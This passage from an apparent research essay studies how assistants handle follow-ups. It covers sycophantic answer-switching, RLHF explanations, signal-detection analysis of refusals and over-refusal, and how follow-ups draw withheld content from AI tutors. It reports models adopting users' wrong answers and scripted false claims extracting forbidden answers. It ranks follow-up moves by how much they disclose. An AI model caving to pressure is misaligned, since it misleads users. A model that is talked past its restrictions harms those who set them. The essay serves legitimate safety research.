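The suggestion of 36 had its strongest effect on problems with no right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98 per cent of its right answers to the solvable problems when the user proposed 36. On the unsolvable problems, it gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times, around 200 times as often as when the user hadn't mentioned the number. DeepSeek, Phi-4 and Mistral also shifted towards 36 on these problems, while GPT-4o hardly did. Most of the models tended to accept the user's number when the problem allowed no calculation to check it against.

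Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, found a similar weakness when they tested 17 models, including the more recent GPT-5.2, on medical questions. They turned multiple-choice questions into conversations. The model first chose between two options. The researchers then added the remaining options one at a time, and the model had to keep its answer or switch. In one version, the right answer was among the options from the start. In another, the researchers removed it, so the model should have chosen "none of the above" and kept that answer throughout.

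GPT-5.2 finished with the right answer on 76 to 90 per cent of questions, depending on the question set. When the right answer was "none of the above", it finished with that answer only 49 to 70 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 53 to 80 per cent and 19 to 41 per cent. These figures include questions that the models got wrong at the outset, so they don't isolate the effect of the later suggestions. However, on every set, both models were worse at maintaining "none of the above" than at maintaining a positive answer.

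Guo and colleagues then checked whether the models switched for good reasons. They took cases in which a model had correctly said "none of the above" and offered it either the right answer or another wrong one. GPT-5.2 accepted the right answer around 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 4 to 21 per cent of the time, so its decisions depended mostly on the medical content. Three models in the Qwen 3 family switched about half the time, whether the new answer was right or wrong.

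The user in this test never argues or insists, and each message explicitly invites the model to switch. Real users can be more forceful. In one 141-turn session from the student logs, a student disputed an answer about a null hypothesis, and ChatGPT reversed itself three times, ending on the student's wrong choice. About a hundred turns later, the same student insisted that a line of code with a faulty file extension was right and submitted it three times, but ChatGPT did not change its answer. So an assistant's firmness can vary within a conversation as well as between models.

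### How training could produce these habits

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and many follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Typically, people compare replies to the same message, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score highly on the reward model. A slight but consistent preference among the raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the assistant.

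Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, argued in 2024 that this process discourages questions. Let U stand for how useful a response is to someone with a particular goal. They point out that RLHF usually looks for the assistant that maximises the expected value of

U(goal, request, reply),

although users would be better served by one that maximises

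U(goal, request, whole conversation).

A clarifying question does badly on the first measure because its benefit comes in a later turn, which the rater never sees. The rater also has to guess the user's goal, and may not notice that the request left something out. In a sample of 600 requests to chatbots, Herlihy and colleagues classified more than 23 per cent as missing something important, and GPT-4 tended to answer such requests directly.

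An invented example shows how judging a whole conversation, rather than a single reply, might favour asking a question over guessing. Suppose a user asks for a houseplant without saying how much light the room gets, and a suitable suggestion earns 10 points. A guess is right 40 per cent of the time, so it earns 4 points on average. Someone judging only the first reply would give a question 0, so the guess scores higher. Over the whole conversation, the question leads to a suggestion that is right 90 per cent of the time, which earns 9 points, or 8 after subtracting 1 for the bother of answering. The question then seems better than the guess, by 8 points to 4.

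But the user can also repair a bad guess. If they reply that the room is dark, the assistant can make the same well-informed suggestion in its next turn. Suppose the bother of correcting the assistant takes 2 points off the value of that suggestion. The guess is then worth 4 + 0.6 × (9 − 2), or 8.2 points, slightly more than the question. If the bother takes off 3 points, the guess is worth only 7.6 and asking is better again. So an assistant that guesses and leaves repair to the user isn't necessarily badly trained, provided the user can easily spot and undo a wrong guess. That is much easier with advice about houseplants than with a diagnosis.

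A preference for long answers would have a similar effect. Herlihy and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Singhal and others observed that raters may like longer and more detailed replies than users do. Shaikh and colleagues mention similar criticism of reward models. An assistant that has learned to write at length can answer an unclear request by covering several interpretations, which would help explain why so many chatbot turns contained more than the user had asked for.

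Agreement may work similarly. Guo and colleagues describe earlier research that attributes sycophancy, going along with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong, partly to RLHF. A rater who shares the user's mistake, or can't check the facts, is likely to prefer the reply that politely accepts the correction. If enough raters do this, the assistant learns that giving way is usually the better response to doubt. Lachenmaier and colleagues similarly suggest that models attempt unsolvable problems because RLHF rewards helpfulness and compliance more than withholding an answer when there isn't one.

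The main evidence for these explanations here is that they fit the behaviour well. Lachenmaier, Shaikh, Su and Cardie, Guo, Herlihy and their co-authors all studied the behaviour of finished models. None of them tested the argument directly by training two versions of the same model, one on ratings of single replies and one on ratings of whole conversations, to see which would ask more questions.

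Herlihy and colleagues tested a remedy by giving models extra instructions to clarify when appropriate. This produced better results for simulated users whose requests were incomplete, but the advantage disappeared as requests became more complete. The finding shows that the models' default behaviour could be improved, but not that the behaviour came from raters.

Guo and colleagues suspect RLHF because larger models were no better at keeping to "none of the above", which suggests to them that the problem isn't a lack of ability. But all of their open models had already had instruction training, so they couldn't compare them with versions from before that training. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4o, so the weakness can shrink in later models, but OpenAI changed too much between the two to tell what helped.

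The shortage of questions may have begun before RLHF. Shaikh and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and others (2024), which found that models tend to follow instructions even without training to do so, probably because the documents they learn from contain so many instructions and answers. If so, RLHF may have strengthened the habit of answering straight away, or merely failed to remove it. Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing the same model before and after each stage of training.

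Developers might also pick up a bias from how users behave after release. In the student logs, ChatGPT's apologies were the strongest predictor that a student would send more messages the following week. Statements of what it couldn't do, which included some policy refusals, predicted fewer messages. A company that trained its assistant to bring people back could end up rewarding concessions, though nothing in the logs shows that OpenAI did this. The finding is also uncertain, because it rests on 36 students and a second analysis of the same data linked stated limitations to longer use of ChatGPT.

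### How far the resemblance goes

Assistants reproduce the outward form of human repair well. If a user says "no, I meant the other one", an assistant will typically apologise, accept the correction and try again. It is harder to tell whether the assistant has reinterpreted the user's original remark.

Pütz and Esposito told ChatGPT, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." It replied with sympathy about the violin. They then edited their next message several times and compared the responses. When they wrote that they hadn't meant the violin and that the bottle broke, ChatGPT apologised and described the accident correctly. When they wrote only that "the other thing" broke and left small pieces of glass, it apologised just as politely but said that a bottle had been dropped. It had included the glass from their correction but left out that the violin fell on the bottle.

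Pütz and Esposito attribute this to how a chatbot handles a conversation. A person remembers the gist of what was said and can return to an interpretation they had passed over. A chatbot receives the text of the conversation so far, including its own mistakes, and generates a continuation. They argue that it therefore has no alternative interpretation to return to, and gets a repair right only when the user's wording happens to supply what it needs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few exchanges with GPT-3.5. Later models are far more capable, and lucky wording is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. But the basic caution still applies, because an apology and a new answer look the same whether or not the model has reconsidered anything.

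Students have sometimes missed out on a repair for the opposite reason. In the 141-turn session, ChatGPT wrongly told the student that a variable name in the programming language R was invalid. The student replied "its fine its right", meaning that the name was correct. ChatGPT took this as praise, thanked the student and offered more help, without correcting its error. A person could have misunderstood the reply too, but a human tutor who knew the student would have had the student's face and tone of voice to go on, and the student would probably have tried again.

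When a person changes an answer after being asked "Are you sure?", the listener can reasonably assume that they checked and found something, although people sometimes change an answer just to be polite. The same assumption would often be right for GPT-5.2 but useless for the Qwen 3 models. With GPT-4o, the greater danger is reading too much into an unchanged answer. Lachenmaier and colleagues doubt that ordinary users know enough about these differences to allow for them.

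## What does it mean for an assistant to lower its threshold?

An assistant may answer a request it has just refused because the user's follow-up contained useful information, or only because the assistant has become more willing to answer. It is rarely possible to tell which from a single conversation. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, can separate the two explanations across many conversations.

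Signal detection theory covers any task that involves telling two kinds of case apart. It assumes that each case provides some amount of evidence, and that a person says "yes" when the evidence passes a cut-off called the criterion. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of juries, citing research that found that the definition of reasonable doubt in jurors' instructions affected how willing they were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

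For an assistant, the two kinds of case are unsafe and safe requests, and saying "yes" means refusing. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit, and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. If H is the proportion of unsafe requests that the assistant refuses and FA is the proportion of safe ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, measures how far apart the assistant's refusals place the two kinds of request. It is zero if the assistant refuses both equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two kinds. It is negative if the assistant leans towards refusing and positive if it leans towards answering.

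When people say that an assistant has "lowered its threshold", they usually mean its threshold for answering. In the formula, c is the threshold for refusing, so that assistant has a higher c.

Overall accuracy mixes the two measures. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two people trying to tell 25 faces they have seen before from 25 new ones. One judges 84 per cent of each kind correctly. The other recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, so scores only 74 per cent overall. Both have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are equally good, but the second person says "yes" more readily.

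### Two ways to refuse less

Suppose an assistant refuses 95 per cent of unsafe requests and 10 per cent of safe ones. Then z(H) is 1.645 and z(FA) is −1.282, which gives

d′ = 1.645 + 1.282 ≈ 2.93

c = −½(1.645 − 1.282) ≈ −0.18

Now suppose users reply without giving any information about their requests, and the assistant becomes more willing to answer anyway. If d′ stays the same and c rises to 0.62, then z(H) falls to 0.84 and z(FA) to −2.08. The assistant now refuses about 80 per cent of unsafe requests and 2 per cent of safe ones.

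An informative follow-up can reduce false refusals without making the assistant refuse fewer unsafe requests. The programmer's explanation that a "child" is a computer process made it clear that the request was safe. If many users gave explanations like this, the assistant might refuse only 2 per cent of safe requests while still refusing 95 per cent of unsafe ones.

| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
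|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the follow-up | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| The assistant only becomes readier to answer | 80% | 2% | 2.93 | 0.62 |
| The follow-ups clear up misunderstandings | 95% | 2% | 3.70 | 0.20 |

A test that used only safe requests would give the last two rows the same score, since false refusals fall from 10 to 2 per cent in both. The test would need to include unsafe requests to detect the harm in the second row.

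The criterion, c, also rises in the last row, although the assistant is no more tolerant of danger than before. The formula measures c from the midpoint between the two kinds of request, and that midpoint moves when the safe ones look safer. A rise in c is therefore a sign of greater tolerance only if d′ has stayed about the same.

Becoming readier to answer can be reasonable. If 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe, the shift in the second row prevents about 800 wrongful refusals but increases the number of unsafe requests answered from 5 to 20. Anyone who thinks a harmful answer is less than about 54 times as bad as a wrongful refusal should prefer the new setting. That is a reason for the developer to choose a different criterion for everyone, but it doesn't justify the assistant changing it whenever a user writes back.

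These calculations assume that the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of request, and that the two curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that yes-or-no data aren't enough to test this. If the assumption is wrong, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved, so small differences in d′ deserve some caution.

### How much a follow-up should count

Whether a follow-up ought to change the decision depends on who is likely to send it. Suppose that one in every hundred people who make a certain request intends to misuse the answer, so the odds of misuse are 1:99. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a follow-up are

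new odds = old odds × (share of ill-intentioned users who send it ÷ share of harmless users who send it)

People can misunderstand an answer whatever their reason for asking, so harmless and ill-intentioned users are probably about equally likely to say "I don't follow". The fraction is then about 1 and the odds stay at 1:99, so a sign of confusion should not change what the assistant withholds.

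A stated purpose can carry some information, but only as far as it is hard to fake. Suppose 60 per cent of harmless users explain what they want the answer for, and 50 per cent of the others give an equally respectable explanation. Then

1/99 × 0.50/0.60 ≈ 1/119

The chance of misuse has fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.83 per cent, which would rarely justify a different answer.

This can be compared directly with the shift in the criterion. Under the equal-width assumption, an unsafe request is e^(d′ × c) times as likely as a safe one to look exactly as dangerous as the cut-off. Multiplying that number by the prior odds gives the odds that a request at the cut-off is unsafe. In the worked example, the number rises from 0.59 to 6.1. With prior odds of 1:99, the assistant at first refuses once the chance of misuse reaches about 0.6 per cent, but after the shift it refuses only once the chance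 reaches nearly 6 per cent. The shift is therefore about tenfold, whereas the stated purpose changed the odds by a factor of 1.2. An assistant that gave the purpose its proper weight would move c only from −0.18 to about −0.12, and would then refuse about 94 per cent of unsafe requests and 9 per cent of safe ones.

The percentages are invented, and the real ones would not stay fixed. If assistants became more helpful to anyone who gave a good reason, ill-intentioned users would have an incentive to give one. If 75 per cent of them did so, compared with 60 per cent of harmless users, the odds that someone who gave a good reason was ill-intentioned would rise to about 1:79, and giving one would be slight evidence of bad intent.

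Evidence that is hard to fake works much better. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving users more access after they verify who they are. If 20 per cent of harmless users but only one in a thousand ill-intentioned users could pass a check, passing it would lower the odds that a user is ill-intentioned from 1:99 to about 1:20,000.

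Some clarifications are useful even if the assistant can't check them. Someone who falsely says that by "child" they mean a computer process gains nothing from the lie, because the answer will only explain computer processes. Changing these odds would make no difference to rules that don't depend on the user's purpose, such as the one protecting the mayor's number.

### How models judge intent

Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one cybersecurity request but complied with another for identical actions because it opened with different words. They argue that stated purpose is an unreliable basis for refusal, and that models should decide mainly on technical content, such as how much of an attack the reply would complete and how often legitimate users need such help. Bayes' rule supports part of this. An open admission of bad intent is strong evidence because harmless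 users hardly ever make one, so a model can reasonably refuse on that basis. But the lack of an admission is very weak evidence of good intent, because most people with bad intentions don't announce them.

Giving a good reason for a request doesn't always make a model less likely to refuse it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 21.8 per cent of prompts that mentioned the user's authorisation or defensive role, and 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove those statements, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. They suggest that a justification may draw attention to how sensitive a request is, or resemble the false claims that people use to get a model to break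 its rules.

This is evidence against the idea that extra context always makes assistants more lenient. But every student had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a false alarm. Without comparable requests from attackers, we can't calculate d′ or c, or tell whether the models would have refused attackers too.

A model's starting assumptions about its users matter too. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered how small open models internally represented a user's intent, and found that refusals changed even though the request stayed the same. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed such assumptions by training copies of one model on different sets of invented documents about why people use AI. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78 per cent of harmless requests,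 while the other copies did so for at most 2 per cent.

The suspicious copy also made little use of evidence about individual users. When a request could serve either good or bad ends, the other versions were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to infer bad intent if the user's earlier requests suggested exploitation than if they suggested helping others. For the suspicious copy, the difference was zero. It inferred bad intent in 99 per cent of these cases, so a history suggesting exploitation could hardly raise the rate, but a history of helpful requests could have lowered it and didn't.

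The model's suspicion of users did not make it safer. On a scale of assistance from 0 to 1, it scored 0.79 on harmless requests, compared with 0.87 for the original model, and 0.27 on malicious ones, compared with 0.03. A stricter criterion would have lowered both scores, so this looks more like a fall in d′. A model's stated view of a user therefore does not reliably predict whether it will refuse them.

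### Moving the criterion without improving judgement

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, showed that sensitivity and criterion can move separately in language models, though they studied decisions to act rather than refusals. They asked models whether a tool suited a situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. They adjusted the internal activity of four models to make them more likely to say that using the tool was sensible, then trained each model to imitate its adjusted copy. This moved the criterion but did not significantly change how well the models told good uses from bad. Training on the correct answers improved that ability and also moved the criterion.

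Their work also shows that a criterion can include biases unrelated to the decision. In 4 of the 16 models they tested with reversed questions, much of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No", which persisted when "No" meant the model should use the tool. An assistant's criterion for refusing could similarly include a general habit of agreeing with the user.

Accuracy can hide such biases. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse various requests. Llama 3.1 405B was better than GPT-5.2 at distinguishing the requests it would refuse from the others (d′ of 3.29 against 2.40). But it predicted refusal far too often, so it was right only 80 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for GPT-5.2. These figures do not measure how well the models recognise danger.

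The most direct evidence about refusals comes from Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, which appeared in November. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the users' requests the same and varied the system prompt for 13 models. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, which told the model to give priority to one of the following:

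- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- clarifying ambiguous ones
- relying on sufficient evidence
- obeying higher-ranking instructions
- distrusting instructions in outside text
- giving safe help
- analysing a supplied text without following it

Each kind came in three levels of detail, from a vague statement of the priority to explicit rules with a fallback for uncertain cases, and each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten open models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

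Gupta and Tanwisuth then measured the size of each factor's effect with partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation that one factor explains after removing what the other factors explain.

| What varied | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| The kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| The level of detail | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The choice of model had the largest effect on both measures. The kind of system prompt affected how readily a model refused much more than how well its refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. The average threshold for refusing, c, was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed direct answers, and it was higher with the direct-answer prompts for all 13 models. At the study's average discrimination, a d′ of about 2.37, these thresholds correspond to refusing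 roughly 81 per cent of unsafe requests and 7 per cent of safe ones with the refusal prompts, and 74 and 4 per cent with the direct-answer prompts. More detailed prompts made models refuse more but did not reliably improve their discrimination.

### When the prompt tells the model to clarify

In this study, assistants were worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones when the prompt put clarification first (average d′ of 2.28) than when it put direct answers first (2.46), although asking a question before deciding should in principle help. The difference was statistically significant but small. With the same criterion, an assistant would refuse about 3 percentage points fewer of the unsafe requests and 1 point more of the safe ones.

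Part of the explanation may be that Gupta and Tanwisuth did not count clarifying questions as refusals. A model that responded to an unsafe request by asking what the user meant therefore scored a miss, although it had disclosed nothing. If one refusal in ten turned into a question, for safe and unsafe requests alike, d′ would fall from the direct-answer prompts' average of 2.46 to about 2.29, almost exactly the drop in the study. But c would rise to about 0.69, and no kind of prompt averaged more than 0.553. So if questions did replace refusals in this way, the clarifying prompts must also have made the models more inclined to refuse in other cases.

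Each test also ended with the model's first reply, so the models never received answers to their questions. The study therefore measured the downside of asking but not the benefit of finding out what the user meant.

Safe completions raise the same difficulty because they also count as non-refusals. A model that replaced flat refusals with careful partial answers would have a higher c without disclosing anything harmful. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted the replies more finely, using a small Llama model that saw only the reply, but it was poor at recognising safe completions. A human rater who checked 105 replies classed 27 as safe completions. The Llama model gave only 5 of those 27 the same label and classed 15 as ordinary compliance. On refusals, which determine d′ and c, the model and the rater agreed in 18 of 21 cases.

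The evidence is thinnest for the most capable models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro contributed only 28 to 30 requests each to the analysis of refusals, because of the cost. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only 8 were unsafe, so each of those accounted for an eighth of the hit rate. The kind of prompt still affected c more than d′ in that comparison, and when they left out the three frontier models. That supports the general pattern, but the samples are too small to show how well any of the three distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones.

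The study varied system prompts rather than user follow-ups. A system prompt is the same whether the request that follows is safe or unsafe, so it gives the model no information about which kind it is facing. At most, it can help the model make better use of what the request contains, so its main effect was, unsurprisingly, on the criterion. A user's follow-up can add facts about the request, so it could improve d′ in a way that no standing instruction can. But a follow-up could also add no information and still move the criterion, as the system prompts did.

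## Which repair moves should be expected to disclose restricted content?

A follow-up is most likely to draw out restricted content when the ordinary helpful answer would supply what the assistant left out. This suggests ranking repair moves by how much new information a cooperative speaker would give in reply. The ranking is an inference from how people and assistants usually behave, and experiments could overturn it.

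A puzzle makes the amounts easy to count. Suppose a teacher sets up an AI tutor that may give hints but never the answer. The puzzle is about a bag of between 1 and 16 marbles. If you sort them into threes, two are left over. If you sort them into fives, one is left over. How many marbles are there? (There are 11.)

A learner who can't get started faces 16 possible answers. If all of them seem equally likely, picking out the right one takes 4 bits of information, because each bit halves the possibilities and 16 halved four times is 1. More generally, a reply that cuts the possibilities from N to M discloses

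log₂(N ÷ M) bits.

The puzzle determines the answer, so someone good at arithmetic can solve it without the tutor. The bits measure how much of the work the tutor does for someone who is stuck.

### Rewording and adding detail

Suppose the tutor suggests starting with the threes, and the learner asks it to put that more simply. The tutor could reply, "Make as many groups of three as you can. Two marbles won't fit into a group." The learner understands the hint better but still has 16 numbers to choose from, so the tutor has disclosed nothing.

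The tutor could also add, "So there must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14," which discloses about 1.7 bits. If it adds that there are more than 8 marbles, only 11 and 14 remain, and it has disclosed 3 bits. The learner would probably see each of these replies as a clearer hint, but the longer ones solve part of the puzzle for the learner.

*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) describes five levels of help that a tutor might have permission to give. Here are the five levels applied to the marbles.

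| What the tutor may do | Example |
|---|---|
| Ask for the learner's next step | "What could you try first?" |
| Point to a smaller task | "Deal with the threes before the fives." |
| State a concept without applying it | "A remainder is what's left when you can't make another full group." |
| Name a procedure for the learner to carry out | "List the numbers that leave two over, then test each one with fives." |
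| Give a worked answer | "Only 11 passes both tests." |

A tutor that rewords a hint stays at the same level of the table, while one that adds specifics usually moves down. Kadir counts a reply as a leak if it states the answer or a decisive calculation, or if it narrows the search so far that the learner no longer works out the key step. Judges may disagree about when a reply has narrowed the search that far. Kadir had three models assess 599 replies from an unguarded Gemini tutor. A majority found a leak in 181 replies, while at least one found a leak in 392.

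Checking hints for the exact answer is easier but misses most of the ways they can disclose it. In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), the final answer appeared word for word in about 8 per cent of hints in the worst case for a small Llama model, and about 2 per cent for a larger one. A word-for-word check would not catch a hint that the number is one more than ten.

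### The predictions

Researchers could test the predictions with the marble puzzle by measuring how often people who can't solve it unaided pick the right number after each kind of follow-up, and after simply asking again. Someone who had learned nothing would be right one time in 16.

The table runs from the most expected disclosure to the least, counted over a whole conversation.

| The user's move | What people normally do | An assistant's likely default | New information | What would refute the prediction |
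|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks it to specify one part | Supply that part | Supplies it, with related details | The detail it had left out | No more disclosure than after a repeated request |
| Asks for an example | Give a concrete case | Works through a similar case in full | The method, sometimes the answer | An example helps users no more than a reworded hint |
| Offers a guess to confirm | Say yes, or say no and correct it | Does the same and explains why | Up to 1 bit from a plain yes or no to a guess that halves the field; more from a correction | Assistants reply to right and wrong guesses alike |
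| Says "No, I meant ..." | Answer the corrected version | Apologises and answers it | Depends on what has changed | The same request gets as much without those words |
| Picks a purpose that the assistant's own question named | Accept the choice and continue | Does the same | None in the question, but possibly a lot in the next reply | An open question about purpose leads to as much disclosure |
| Says "What?" | Repeat | Rewords at greater length | Whatever the extra length adds | It gets as much as a request to specify |
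| Asks why the assistant refused | Give a reason | Cites a rule or a risk | Mostly about the rule | Reasons often help users find the answer |
| Asks for simpler wording or the meaning of a word | Say the same thing more plainly | Does so, perhaps adding a step | Little or none | Rewording at the same level of detail still reveals the answer |

The order of the middle rows is least certain, because it depends on what users include in a correction and how many guesses they make.

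The benchmark in *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing some of these rows. Its simulated users send seven kinds of follow-up, including explaining a purpose, rewording the request, objecting to a refusal and saying "I see, okay." But they never ask the assistant to define a term or confirm a guess, so the benchmark can't establish the whole order.

Users can end up using the riskier moves without meaning to. When one signal of trouble fails, people tend to try a more specific one. A learner who begins with "What?" may then ask which numbers the tutor means, and then "Is it 11?" With each message, the learner makes the problem clearer to the tutor but also asks for a more revealing answer.

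### Asking for more detail

"What does 'left over' mean?" and "Which numbers leave two over?" are about the same part of a hint, but only the second is a request for something the tutor hasn't said. The tutor can explain the words without ruling out any of the 16 candidates, but listing the numbers rules out 11 of them. The prediction that specifying discloses most therefore applies only to the second question.

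Even a definition can be restricted, as when the survey interviewers weren't allowed to say what counted as furniture. If the withheld information is what a term refers to, answering a request to define the term discloses it.

A request for an example is harder to assess. The tutor might invent another bag of at most 16 marbles, which leaves one over when counted in fours and two over when counted in sevens. The tutor lists 1, 5, 9 and 13 for the fours and 2, 9 and 16 for the sevens, and points out that only 9 is on both. This says nothing about the learner's own bag, but a learner who can follow the example can use the same method to get 11, so the example has given them all 4 bits.

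Researchers on AI tutors disagree about whether giving a worked example of a similar problem counts as disclosure. Kadir allows for a mode in which the tutor gives an example with the same structure, as long as it doesn't reveal the target answer. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, treat a fully worked version of the same problem with different numbers as a way around the rule. A teacher could reasonably take either view, since a learner who copies the method and understands it has learned what the puzzle was meant to teach. But if an assistant's rules restrict a method rather than a particular result, a worked example discloses the whole method, whatever numbers it uses.

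A user who says "What?" gives the assistant much less direction. People usually respond to "What?" by repeating themselves, in case the listener didn't hear, but a chatbot's reply is still on the screen, so repeating it would seem useless or rude. OpenDialog's *Types of repair*, part of the documentation for a chatbot-building platform, suggests a paraphrase when a user says "I don't get it."

Dingemanse and colleagues estimated that open repair signals, such as "What?", make up only 9 per cent of listeners' repair signals when the puzzling remark answers a question, compared with the usual 39 per cent. A bare "What?" after an assistant's answer may therefore express surprise or disagreement, and the assistant has to guess what the user means.

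An assistant can answer "What?" with a paraphrase that discloses nothing restricted. The risk comes from its tendency to volunteer more than the user asked for, so "What?" should lead to some disclosure, but less than a question that identifies the missing detail. If both led to equal disclosure, the length of the reply would probably matter more than the specificity of the question.

### Corrections, reasons and the assistant's own questions

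Suppose the tutor has listed the numbers that leave a remainder of two when divided by three, and the learner writes, "No, I meant the fives." The tutor apologises and lists 1, 6, 11 and 16. Only 11 is on both lists, so the learner now has the answer, even though the correction may be sincere and the new list is no more detailed than the old one.

The learner still has the first list after correcting the tutor, and a tutor that treats the correction as a fresh start will overlook that.

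Some corrections should change the answer, as the programmer's explanation of "child" did, while others merely repeat the request. Researchers could test whether the form of a correction matters by sending assistants the same new facts with and without "No, I meant". If the assistants disclosed the same amount either way, only the facts would matter. The phrase would probably increase disclosure, because listeners normally defer to speakers about what they meant.

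Asking why an assistant refused should disclose less, provided the assistant gives a general reason. "Your teacher wants you to find the number yourself" reveals nothing about the number. However, if the learner has just guessed 11 and the tutor says, "I can't confirm that because it would give away the answer," the learner can tell that 11 is correct. A reason is safe if the tutor would have given the same one whatever the number was. A good reason also shows the user what they could change about the request. That helps some people get round the rule, but people with harmless aims need the same information to ask for something the assistant can provide.

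An assistant's own clarifying question can also show users how to get restricted content. If the learner asks for the answer, the tutor might ask, "Are you a teacher who needs this for marking, or a student working on the puzzle?" The question contains no information about the marbles, but it suggests which reply will get the answer. A stated purpose is weak evidence if it is easy to fake, and once the tutor has named an acceptable one, anyone can choose it. Asking "What do you need it for?" at least leaves users to supply their own reason.

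Simple claims of this kind can work on small models. Muttineni and colleagues gave two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, 60 maths problems and told them not to reveal final answers. Scripted learners then claimed to be teachers who needed the answer for grading, or to have solved the problem already. They got the answer in 67 per cent of attempts with Qwen and 75 per cent with Phi. The learners volunteered these claims, so the figures don't show how much more often they would have succeeded if the tutor had listed the acceptable purposes. Kadir's design avoids the problem by ignoring learners' own claims and requiring an instructor's record, an accessibility plan or a platform policy to authorise a worked answer.

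### Confirming a guess

Guesses that divide the possibilities evenly would get the learner from 16 numbers to one in four questions.

1. Is it more than 8? Yes, so it is between 9 and 16.
2. Is it more than 12? No, so it is between 9 and 12.
3. Is it more than 10? Yes, so it is 11 or 12.
4. Is it even? No, so it is 11.

The tutor has said only "yes" and "no", and each answer disclosed 1 bit. Guessing individual numbers is slower. A first guess such as "Is it 7?" discloses about 0.34 bits on average, because it has a 1 in 16 chance of a yes, which would disclose all 4 bits, and a 15 in 16 chance of a no, which would disclose about 0.09 bits. But people often correct a wrong guess by giving the right answer ("No, it's 11"), and the tutor may do the same, in which case one guess is enough.

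*The multimodal nature of communicative efficiency in social interaction* reports that 83.3 per cent of the repair signals between pairs of people were guesses for the other person to confirm or correct, and that these guesses took the least combined effort to resolve. An assistant that treated guesses as a sign of bad intent would be wrong about most of the people who made them.

Some tests of tutors don't count confirmation as disclosure. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts "20 + 4" as leaking the answer to 2 × 12, because it is an equivalent form, but doesn't count a tutor's confirmation of something the student has already said. That rule is sensible if the student worked out the answer. But if the student is trying one number after another, they learn which is right only from the tutor's "yes", and the marking scheme wouldn't count that as a leak.

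### When declining gives the answer away

A tutor might try to avoid this by correcting wrong guesses and declining to comment on the right one. If the learner asks whether the answer is 14, the tutor says no, but when the learner asks whether it is 11, the tutor says it can't comment. The learner then knows that the answer is 11, so the refusal discloses as much as a "yes" would, even though it doesn't state the number.

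Computer scientists faced the same problem with databases of private figures, such as salaries. Users may ask for totals or maximums but must not learn any individual's figure. A program called an auditor checks each new query and denies it if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal someone's figure.

*Query Auditing*, a university lecture by Shmatikov, gives an example from Kobbi Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three private numbers and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor denies the query. With a sum of 15, the largest must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, say 8, the auditor could have answered, because the user wouldn't know which of the three it was. If it is exactly 5, all three must be 5, and the answer would expose them. So the user can infer from the denial that all three numbers are 5.

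Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing* (2013 journal version, *Denials leak information*), proposed a rule that prevents this. The auditor may base its decision on the new query, the earlier queries and their answers, but not on the hidden data. Anyone with the same history could then predict whether the auditor would deny the query, so they learn nothing new from a denial.

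The marble tutor can follow this rule too. Suppose the teacher lets it answer guesses as long as at least four numbers remain possible, and the learner asks whether the number is 10, 11 or 12. If the tutor checks the true answer and sees that "yes" would leave only three numbers, it declines. For any other number, it would have answered "no", because that leaves 13 possibilities. Declining therefore reveals that the number is 10, 11 or 12.

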